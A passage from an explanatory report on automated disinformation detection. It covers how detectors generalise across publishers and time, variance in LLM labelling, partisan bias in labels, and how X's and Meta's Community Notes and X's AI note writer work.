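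As an alternative, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each explanation with a professional fact-check and rate the contradiction between them from 0 to 10. When they counted ratings of 3 or less as acceptable, the method matched the reviewers' judgements 68% of the time. They chose that cut-off because it best fitted those same judgements, so 68% is optimistic, and they advise against using the method as the main measure. An explanation can also avoid contradicting a fact-check by saying very little.

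### New publishers, topics and periods

Researchers usually test a detector by shuffling a dataset and holding back a fifth of it. Articles from the same sites, about the same events, then appear in both the training and test sets, so a shortcut such as recognising the site works as well in the test as in training. To find out whether a model generalises, researchers have to hold back whole publishers, topics or periods.

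Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested five older detectors, using MBFC's ratings of publishers as labels. They scored the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake article above a randomly chosen credible one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector based on words and pairs of words had an AUC of 0.97 on a shuffled split of NELA-GT articles but 0.72 on articles from sites absent from its training data. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted the names of news sites from the text, but house style may still have identified the sites. The *New York Times*, for example, calls the president "Mr."

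Another detector used only features of style and emotion, such as punctuation, sentence complexity and pronouns. On articles about the 2016 election, its AUC was 0.80 on the shuffled split, 0.73 on new sites and 0.82 on later articles. Its AUC was lower than the previous detector's on the shuffled split but fell less on new sites.

All five detectors flagged articles from credible conservative sites more often than articles from credible liberal ones, though for the style-based detector the difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test. The detector with the best F1, which looked only at which users had shared an article, had a false-alarm rate 40 percentage points higher for the conservative sites. The style-based detector's F1 was 0.03 lower, and the gap in its false-alarm rates was 10 points.

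Bozarth and Budak suggest that the detectors may have had too few liberal fake news sites to learn from. They also mention that some established conservative outlets had repeated claims that began on fake news sites. If so, some of the "false alarms" were correct and the articles' labels were wrong. One set of publisher labels is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the researchers recommend repeating such tests with other sources of ground truth.

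News also changes after training ends. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) found in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack* that text-based detectors got worse as the content changed. They then simulated publishers who altered their articles to mislead a detector. Detectors trained once were vulnerable, but those that kept learning from new articles could recover.

Kishi and colleagues measured the same decline in more recent data. Their model trained on NELA-GT-2019 had a macro-F1 of 0.787 on other articles from that edition and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, although the labelling policy was the same. Not all of the fall is due to time, because the 2020 edition also covers 519 sources instead of 261, and the share of articles labelled fake rises from 22% to 52%, which alone can change a macro-F1 score.

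Most research has not used such tests. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 well-cited papers on misinformation detection, found that about 70% of those that gave performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Among papers on news articles, 42% trained a classifier on particular topics, such as the 2016 election, and tested it on other texts about the same topics. Only one tested its detector against deliberate evasion, and accuracy fell from above 80% to about 50%. Roughly half of the papers on individual claims relied on LIAR or PolitiFact data, and only one reported real-time test results, though about 30% cited the slowness of human fact-checkers as a motive.

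Xiao and Mayer conclude that fully automatic detection had limited success against misinformation written by people. They deferred a full discussion of language models, so their conclusion applies mainly to trained classifiers. It is fair for most of that work, because a high score on familiar topics and publishers gives little reason to expect a high score on future news.

### Changing only the definition

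In all these tests the definition stays roughly the same and the texts change. To isolate the effect of a definition, researchers would ask people to label the same texts under two definitions, train the same model separately on each set of labels, and test both trained models against both sets. Few experiments come close to this design.

Sahitaj and colleagues gave the same model the same PolitiFact claims on scales of two, three and five ratings, but these scales all divided the same concept, only more or less finely. Stähelin and colleagues compared two propaganda schemes, but on different tweets. When Thibault and colleagues added a third category for unclear claims to their keyword test, the program's macro-F1 on Twitter16 fell from 0.66 to 0.55, but the addition also brought new claims into the data and made guessing harder.

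Kishi and colleagues kept the texts and the model fixed and changed whether the model saw labels. They started with one of the smaller collections and added the NELA-GT-2019 articles in two ways. In one version the model received each publisher's rating as the label. In the other it received the articles without labels, and training only encouraged it to give stable answers when the input changed slightly. Some of the macro-F1 scores were:

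| Labelled collection | Tested on | No extra articles | Extra articles, no labels | Extra articles, publisher labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | FakeNewsNet | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.589 |
| ISOT | Kaggle | 0.354 | 0.401 | 0.704 |
| Kaggle | ISOT | 0.816 | 0.616 | 0.927 |
| ISOT | ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The publisher labels raised macro-F1 by an average of 27 points across all the tests on unfamiliar collections, but lowered it by 0.7 points when the test articles came from the same collection as the original labels. Crude labels on more than 400,000 varied articles therefore taught the model something useful for classifying unfamiliar collections that careful labels on a narrow collection had not.

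The NELA-GT model scored 0.961 on ISOT, but it is not clear what it had learned that carried over. ISOT's labels in effect record whether an article came from Reuters, and NELA-GT's record whether its publisher has a good reputation. A model that had learned the typical features of reputable publishers' articles would do well on both, so the score may reflect this shared proxy. A high score on an unfamiliar dataset is good evidence that a model detects falsehood only if the two sets of labels come from different kinds of judgement.

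### A definition in the prompt

Language models make the missing experiment much easier to run. A researcher can keep the same posts and model, replace the definition in the prompt, and relabel the posts without training anything. The definition then affects the labels directly, whereas it affects a trained classifier only through the labelled examples.

Using a model that was not trained on a dataset removes the shortcuts specific to that dataset. In Kishi and colleagues' tests, a small Llama 3.1 model without training on the collections had a macro-F1 of 0.667 on Kaggle and 0.604 on FakeNewsNet, almost the same as the BERT model trained on NELA-GT's publisher labels. On ISOT, where recognising the publisher helps most, the Llama model scored 0.851 and BERT scored 0.961.

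The model still has to interpret the definition, and it fills gaps with what it learned about the words elsewhere. This is probably why GPT-5 had trouble with a dataset that counted any text with at least one propaganda technique as propaganda. A model's mistakes are also more uniform than a team of labellers' mistakes. If it misreads a phrase in the prompt, it may do so for every post in the dataset, with no second labeller with different habits to disagree.

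Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, show how differently the same definitions can be applied. They collected 97,696 posts from X that contained the words "election" and "2024" and were written between October 2024 and July 2025. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025 and since superseded, labelled every post using the same prompt. The prompt defined five categories, and a post could belong to several or none. For a sample of 1,000 posts, three crowd workers per post also applied the definitions.

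| Category | Share of posts, lowest to highest model | Kappa between models | Kappa between people | Kappa between a model and the people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 16.7–26.9% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Hate speech | 4.3–8.6% | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Sensationalism | 18.8–38.7% | 0.60 | 0.23 | |
| Speculation | 32.8–58.6% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 |
| Satire | 3.6–7.7% | 0.53 | 0.16 | |

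Two cells are blank because the paper prints identical figures for sensationalism and satire for all six models, which is probably a mistake. For "speculation", the choice of model changes the label of at least 25,000 posts. Depending on the model, a journalist using the same posts and definition could report that a third of the election debate was speculative, or well over half.

Wang and colleagues take the models' higher agreement with one another as a sign that they label more reliably than people. But models trained on much the same text may make the same errors, and on speculation they agreed with one another far more than with the people. The human labels can't be used to judge who was right, since the people hardly agreed among themselves. Combining the models by majority vote raised agreement with people for some categories, though for speculation the small Llama model alone agreed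 with people more than any combination of three models did.

The wording of the definition also matters. The paper's main text describes speculation as bold assertions "lacking credible evidence", often predictions or allegations. The prompt, which the crowd workers also used, describes it as circulating unverified claims "for political advantage", "driven by partisan interests" and amplified in echo chambers. "The governor will lose by ten points" fits the main text's description if the author gives no evidence. It fits the prompt's only if the author also has a partisan motive, and nobody can tell from one post whether an echo chamber is amplifying it. Anyone who uses these labels to measure unsupported claims is relying on the main text's definition, which the models never received.

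Smaller changes of wording can have the same effect, as the paraphrases of PolitiFact's "mostly false" showed. An author who rewrites a definition only for clarity may therefore change its meaning without noticing.

### From labels to research findings

Many researchers want labels in order to answer a question, such as whether one party's politicians share more misleading posts than another's. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to the wrong answer. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, three of them on misinformation, fake news and factual accuracy, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task.

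They built 2,361 hypotheses from these tasks, such as that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted an error if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction. The larger models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors.

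A model's accuracy on the labelling task explained only part of the risk of error. The strongest predictor was how close a result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. Errors were no less common on tasks where people agreed well. Differences between prompts accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation.

That last figure seems to conflict with another of Baumann and colleagues' findings. By choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. For 68% of the real differences, some combination reversed the direction. The two findings are compatible because careful prompting does little to make errors less likely on average, while having many prompts and models gives a researcher many chances. Each task had at least 90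 combinations. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a false finding, the probability of getting at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.99

Real combinations are not independent, so the probability is lower, but a researcher who wants a particular result needs only one.

These error rates assume that the human labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues made that assumption easier to defend by removing the items on which labellers disagreed. But this also removed posts like the murder post, which two careful people could label differently and for which "the wrong conclusion" has no clear meaning. The study's prompts were paraphrases of the same instructions, so it measures the effect of changing the wording, not the definition. A researcher who could also choose among the definitions in use would have even more combinations available.

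Human labels offered the best protection against false findings. Using 100 of them alone kept the false positive rate at about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt before seeing results, register that choice publicly and report every combination they tried. This stops researchers from picking a convenient answer, but the combination they registered may still happen to give the wrong one.

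## Who decides what counts as disinformation

Registering a model and a prompt in advance stops researchers from picking a convenient result, but somebody still has to choose the definition that goes into the prompt. Critics argue that this choice is political and that a classifier makes it look technical. Their argument has four premises:

1. Definitions of disinformation contain words that express values, such as "harm" and "misleading".
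2. People with different politics apply those words differently.
3. A model trained on their labels repeats their choices across millions of posts.
4. The model's errors may therefore fall more heavily on one political side.

### Values in the definition

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that developers decide what misinformation is before they train anything, and then turn that decision into data. Hayward (2021), in *Conceptualizing Disinformation*, argues that calling something disinformation is an ethical claim as well as a factual one, because people normally blame anyone who intends to deceive. Policy definitions also include "public harm", and people disagree about what harms the public.

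The first premise is much weaker for the label "false", because whether poll workers printed 40,000 ballots overnight (A) does not depend on the labeller's values. Values do affect which posts people check, so they can skew a dataset even if every label is correct.

### Partisan labellers

There is good evidence for the second premise among members of the public. In *Analyzing Biases in Perception of Truth in News Stories*, Babaei, Kulshrestha and colleagues had 100 people judge each of 150 fact-checked stories on a five-step scale from "false" to "true", after a few seconds' thought. Most Democrats believed a story that Donald Trump's administration had shut down the White House comment line, which Snopes had rated "mostly false", and most Republicans did not. Opinion split the other way on a story claiming that a surgeon who had exposed "Clinton Foundation corruption in Haiti" had died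 in suspicious circumstances, which Snopes had rated "false".

The volunteers who write and rate X's Community Notes also show partisan bias. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian et al., 2026) reviews research in which a contributor's party often predicted their judgement better than the content did. The bias was much smaller on non-political posts.

These people judged quickly or chose what to judge, so the results are weaker evidence about trained labellers who research every claim. The results also do not show that truth depends on the labeller's party, because a search could find the answers for both news stories, and each party's supporters were mostly wrong about one of them.

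### Repeating a verdict

Meta's systems put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025, according to company reports cited in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Software finds copies of a claim that fact-checkers have already rated and applies the same label, so fact-checkers did not examine each labeled piece.

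A mistaken verdict can spread in the same way. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe how Western media dismissed the idea that Covid-19 came from a Wuhan laboratory as a conspiracy theory for most of 2020. Early in 2021, fact-checkers changed their account as calls for an investigation grew. During the controversy, Facebook automatically labelled an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and corrected the label after the publisher complained. Software repeats correct verdicts just as widely, so this repetition explains why a labelling mistake matters but not which side it will hurt.

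### Unequal errors and unequal falsehood

The last premise is the hardest to test. If a detector flags one party's supporters more often, they may be posting more falsehoods, or the detector may be making more mistakes about them. Suppose it examines 1,000 posts from supporters of each of two parties, P and Q, and flags 140 of P's and 95 of Q's. Either explanation fits:

| | False posts | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | Total flags | Share of true posts flagged |
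|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P posts more falsehoods: P | 120 | 96 | 44 | 140 | 5% |
| P posts more falsehoods: Q | 60 | 48 | 47 | 95 | 5% |
| Detector errs more on P: P | 60 | 48 | 92 | 140 | 10% |
| Detector errs more on P: Q | 60 | 48 | 47 | 95 | 5% |

Even when the error rates are equal, the flags are not equally reliable. In the first two rows, 69% of the flags on P's posts are correct but only 51% of those on Q's. Any detector that raises false alarms will have this problem if one party posts more falsehoods, so a platform has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags.

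There is evidence for both explanations. Bozarth and Budak's detectors raised more false alarms on credible conservative sites than on credible liberal ones, which points to unequal errors. In Park and colleagues' study, unequal rates of false articles accounted for nearly all of the accuracy gap between left- and right-leaning articles. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Renault et al. (2025), who found that Republican users' posts were more likely to receive Community Notes. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so left-wing raters alone could not have produced this result. But contributors choose which posts to write about, and early in the programme most notes were on posts by users who seemed to lean liberal.

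To separate the two explanations, an auditor needs to know the true status of each post, which is usually in dispute. If the test labels contain the same mistakes as the detector, the last two rows of the table will look like the first two. An audit is therefore more convincing if people from both parties research the test posts and label them independently. It should also report false alarms and misses separately for each side. Babaei and colleagues similarly separate belief in false stories from disbelief in true ones, because the two errors can cancel out in an average.

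### Who should apply the word

Tim Hayward's *The Problem of Disinformation* (2024) develops his criticism further, arguing that establishing a case of disinformation takes at least three investigations: whether a claim is false, whether people are coordinating to spread it, and whether it causes harm. Many researchers do only one of these and then recommend ways to fight "disinformation", which risks suppressing inconvenient truths. The criticism fits datasets such as MALINT, whose fact-checkers used the label without establishing intent. It applies less to someone who only calls a claim false. Hayward also admits that if the word required falsity, coordination and harm together, many cases that worry people would not count as disinformation.

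Defenders of labelling answer that many falsehoods are clear and competent checkers agree about them. The comparisons of fact-checking organisations support this, since one organisation almost never called a statement true when another called it false. That is a good defence of labelling the forged-ballots post (A) "false", but it gives little support for labelling accurate yet misleading posts such as the murder post (B), because fact-checkers who know all the facts can still disagree about them.

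Other researchers want the public to help write the definition. Zaghouani proposes that communities choose the texts, define the labels and review difficult cases, with representatives on review boards and a way to seek redress. Labels designed for English debates may, for example, misdescribe an argument that relies on the Arabic word *shura* (consultation), which implies religious and communal authority that the English "deliberation" lacks. Zaghouani offers no experiment on whether such participation improves labels. Public participation seems better suited to deciding which harms justify action than to establishing facts, since a vote by a citizens' panel would be no evidence about whether anybody printed the ballots. A panel dominated by one group might also define another group's grievances as disinformation.

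### How Community Notes works

Community Notes gives ordinary users a large part of the decision. X, then called Twitter, launched it in January 2021, and Meta's version works in much the same way. A note goes through these steps:

1. **Joining.** On X, contributors need an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record. They begin by rating other people's notes and may write their own once they have earned enough points. They earn points when their ratings match a note's eventual status.
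2. **Writing.** A contributor chooses a post and explains what is wrong or missing, with a source. Meta's *Community Notes* sets a limit of 500 characters and requires a link. Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes.
3. **Rating.** Other contributors on X rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".
4. **Scoring.** A program looks for agreement among contributors who have usually disagreed.
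5. **Display.** If there is enough agreement, everyone sees the note under the post. Otherwise, only contributors see it.

These steps do not define disinformation. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* lists the reasons a contributor on X can choose from when marking a post as misleading: factual error, manipulated media, missing important context, outdated information, an unverified claim presented as fact, satire that people might take seriously, or "other". The forged-ballots post (A) contains a factual error, the murder post (B) lacks context, and the cropped daylight-tax story (D) is satire that people might take seriously. If somebody writes a note on "The government has sold out the country" (C), another contributor can reply that the post is an opinion and needs no note. The bribery story (E) fits the list poorly because the deception lies in the network spreading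 it.

The platform still decides which questions contributors answer. X used to ask them whether many people would believe a post and whether it could do considerable harm, but it removed these questions in 2024, according to Full Fact (2025). Since then, the data have contained no direct record of whether contributors thought a misleading post was dangerous.

### Why a majority is not enough

In the pilot version, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings appeared under posts. Contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own side, so the larger side could win simply by turning up. X replaced this rule with what it calls a bridging algorithm. The basic model predicts each rating as

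rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

where *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program works out these positions from past ratings and never asks anyone which party they support. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and a note needs a high value to appear.

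Suppose that there are two camps, at +1 and −1 on the scale, that raters are equally generous, and that a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Then *μ* + *i*ₙ is simply the average of the two camps' "helpful" shares, however many people each camp has:

| Note | Helpful, camp 1 | Helpful, camp 2 | All raters | *μ* + *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan jibe | 100 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 91% | 0.50 |
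| Correction both camps accept | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Accurate note one camp dislikes | 95 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 88% | 0.58 |

The bridging rule ranks the correction above the partisan jibe, whereas a majority rule would do the opposite. The real program also attributes as much of the pattern as it can to viewpoint, which makes high scores harder to reach.

The bridging rule has a serious drawback, shown in the last row. An accurate note can score below a blander one because one camp dislikes it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case from the Los Angeles mayoral election. Influencers presented changing vote totals on the Associated Press website as proof that officials were rigging the count against candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed this. Both people and AI programs wrote notes,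 but none won enough agreement to appear.

Such cases seem to be common. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared. They also cite simulations in which a small fraction of poor raters could suppress helpful notes. People have tried to do this. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note on one of the channel owner's posts, and the note later lost its "helpful" status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change.

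A single scale of viewpoints may also be too simple. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings with a second scale added. Some notes had the same low helpfulness score in both versions, so the single scale did not cause their low scores, and some of them may just have been less helpful.

### Crowd labels and professional labels

Studies of how well crowds judge truth reach different conclusions, probably because the raters did different amounts of work. Babaei and colleagues, whose raters gave quick impressions, found that the crowd's average often differed considerably from the fact-checkers' rating. *In Crowd Veritas*, a doctoral thesis on crowdsourced fact-checking, found that non-experts who looked for sources and justified their answers often agreed with experts.

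Community Notes also does well on the posts it covers. In research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, contributors' classifications often agreed with professional ones. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 97% of the notes it examined on Covid-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. But contributors are not independent of professionals, since about one note in twenty refers to a fact-checking source.

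The groups differ more in what they cover. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Notes are also slow to appear. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, they took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had usually reached 80% of its audience.

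A displayed note is a fairly good sign that a post is misleading, but a missing note is almost no evidence either way. In another study in their review, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one rated helpful. A developer who labelled all of those posts "credible" would train the model to treat the claims about Pratt's election as credible. Accurate notes are less likely to appear on polarising subjects, so training only on posts with displayed notes would also leave the model with few examples of the political falsehoods it most needs to recognise.

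### What platforms rely on in late 2026

X relies on its users to decide which notes appear but has automated much of the writing. Miller and colleagues, who work for X, report that the company's AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that by September, six X-run accounts were writing 55% of the notes shown. It was not clear that X was behind most of these notes until its engineers described the system that autumn.

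The AI writer is a large-scale example of a model trained on crowd labels. One component predicts whether a post will get a helpful note and prioritises posts with high scores. Its inputs include the post's text and how often the author has received notes. Like a publisher label, this lets past judgements about an account influence how its next post is treated. Another component, trained on raters' verdicts, favours notes that address the post's claims without expressing an opinion. Both are trained to predict what contributors will accept, which usually overlaps with what is true but can differ from it.

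Meta has replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes and is testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, but it has given no date for replacing fact-checkers there, The Straits Times reports. Meta's Oversight Board objects that the notes often depend on fact-checking. The board has not assessed how well the notes work overall in the United States.

Unlike a fact-checker's "false" rating, a note does not reduce a post's reach. But contributors can write notes on politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate.

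Mündges contrasts Meta's 50,000 American notes in about a year and a half with 49.34 million fact-check labels in the EU. The figures measure different things, since one note can appear on several copies of a post if contributors agree, while the European figure includes every copy. Meta told Mantzarlis that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme. Meta has not released data that would settle the comparison.

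Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta had displayed in the month before the November 2026 US congressional election. About a quarter concerned US politics. Many of the notes added only opinions or unnecessary context rather than checking facts, so a developer could not safely treat every displayed note on Meta's platforms as a sign of falsehood.

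### Publishing the rules and the disagreements

The simplest remedy is to publish the label scheme, each labeller's answers and the rule for combining them. X publishes its ratings and scoring program, so *Two Fault Lines* could refit the model. Meta's public page links to about 40 notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis could study the election notes only because the page also exposed a fuller data feed.

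Publishing costs little money but can expose labellers to pressure. Pseudonyms seem to help. After X stopped linking contributors' notes to their profiles, contributors posted more often and more neutrally, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. Publishing the rules also helps people get round them. Publishing a disagreement does not settle it, but it lets outsiders recalculate the results under another rule.

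### Training on the spread of opinions

Developers can use the split between labellers to train a model as well as to score it. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* takes a similar approach. It defines a post's credibility as the probability that a randomly chosen person would not call it misinformative, and estimates this from Community Notes. Suppose one note calls the murder post misleading, and 30 raters find the note helpful while 20 do not. The method counts the 30 as agreeing that the post misleads and the 20 as disagreeing, so the credibility score is 20/50, or 0.40. A majority label would be "misleading" and would not record that 20 raters disagreed.

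Using the ratings as well as the notes made the scores about ten times less variable, but this doesn't show that the scores are correct, and the researchers call their definition a stipulation. A rater may also have marked a note "not helpful" because it was rude or badly sourced, without thinking the post was accurate.

The main drawback is the number of raters needed. The standard error of a proportion *p* estimated from *n* raters is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If opinion is evenly split, it is 0.29 with three raters and 0.05 with 100. Posts in the X data averaged 1.65 notes each. The researchers therefore add a label generated by a language model, which matters most for posts with the fewest notes.

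The average also hides who disagrees. A score of 0.5 could mean that everybody was unsure or that two parties were certain of opposite answers. Developers can avoid this by recording the proportions for each party. Training on the spread of opinions works poorly for plain factual claims, because half the raters believing the White House comment-line story had no effect on whether it was true. It works better for judgements such as "misleading", where labellers may differ because they have different readers in mind.

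### Letting the model abstain

A model can leave a post unlabeled and pass it to a person. Suppose it correctly labels 95% of 700 easy posts and 60% of 300 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 84.5%. If it passes the hard posts to people instead, its accuracy on the rest is 95%, and checkers who spend ten minutes on each hard post need 50 hours. This works only if the model can identify which posts are hard.

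X's AI writer is evidence that abstaining saves effort. It can decline to draft a note if a post needs no context or if it can't find adequate sources. Other programs reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on early ratings. The AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Miller and colleagues do not measure the effect of abstaining separately, so some of this efficiency may come from speed or from choosing widely seen posts.

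Requiring agreement reduces coverage, and the gaps may be uneven. X's filters predict whether contributors will agree on a note, so the program that deletes notes may not reliably distinguish an accurate note on a divisive claim from a bad one. This could steer the system away from the most disputed subjects. Developers who report accuracy should therefore also report how many posts the model left unlabeled, for each topic and political side.

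### Separate outputs

Zaghouani recommends separating factual verification, rhetorical analysis and normative judgement, because each needs a different kind of evidence and holds different people accountable. For the five test posts, the results might look like this:

| Post | Factual accuracy | Rhetoric | Judgement left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged ballots (A) | False | Plain statement | Remove it or add a correction? |
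| Murders (B) | Accurate; omits that two became three | Selective figure | Is the omission serious enough to act on? |
| "Sold out" (C) | Not checkable without context | Loaded language | Should anybody restrict an insult? |
| Daylight tax (D) | False | Satire without its source | Treat it as a joke or a deception? |
| Bribery (E) | Accurate | Ordinary news report | Act against the network, the story or neither? |

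The bribery story would also need an output based on the behaviour of the accounts, as in Hayward's separate investigation of coordination.

Evidence for separating a classifier's outputs is indirect. *In Crowd Veritas* had people judge seven dimensions of truthfulness separately. The separate judgments made the results easier to interpret and helped models predict the overall rating. But all seven dimensions concerned truthfulness, so the experiment did not test whether separating facts from rhetoric and values leads to fairer moderation.

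Labellers have to answer more questions for each post, and some of the answers will be unreliable, since even trained people often disagree about which rhetorical techniques a post uses. A platform must also combine the outputs into one action, for example by reducing the reach of posts that are false and concern voting. The rule for combining them is a value judgement, but users can read and object to it, and the platform can change it without relabelling its data.

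"Misleading" does not belong under any single output, because the murder post's omission can be checked as a fact but its importance depends on the reader. Labellers could record the missing number under factual accuracy, and the people who make the normative judgement would then decide how much a missing fact must change readers' beliefs before the platform acts.
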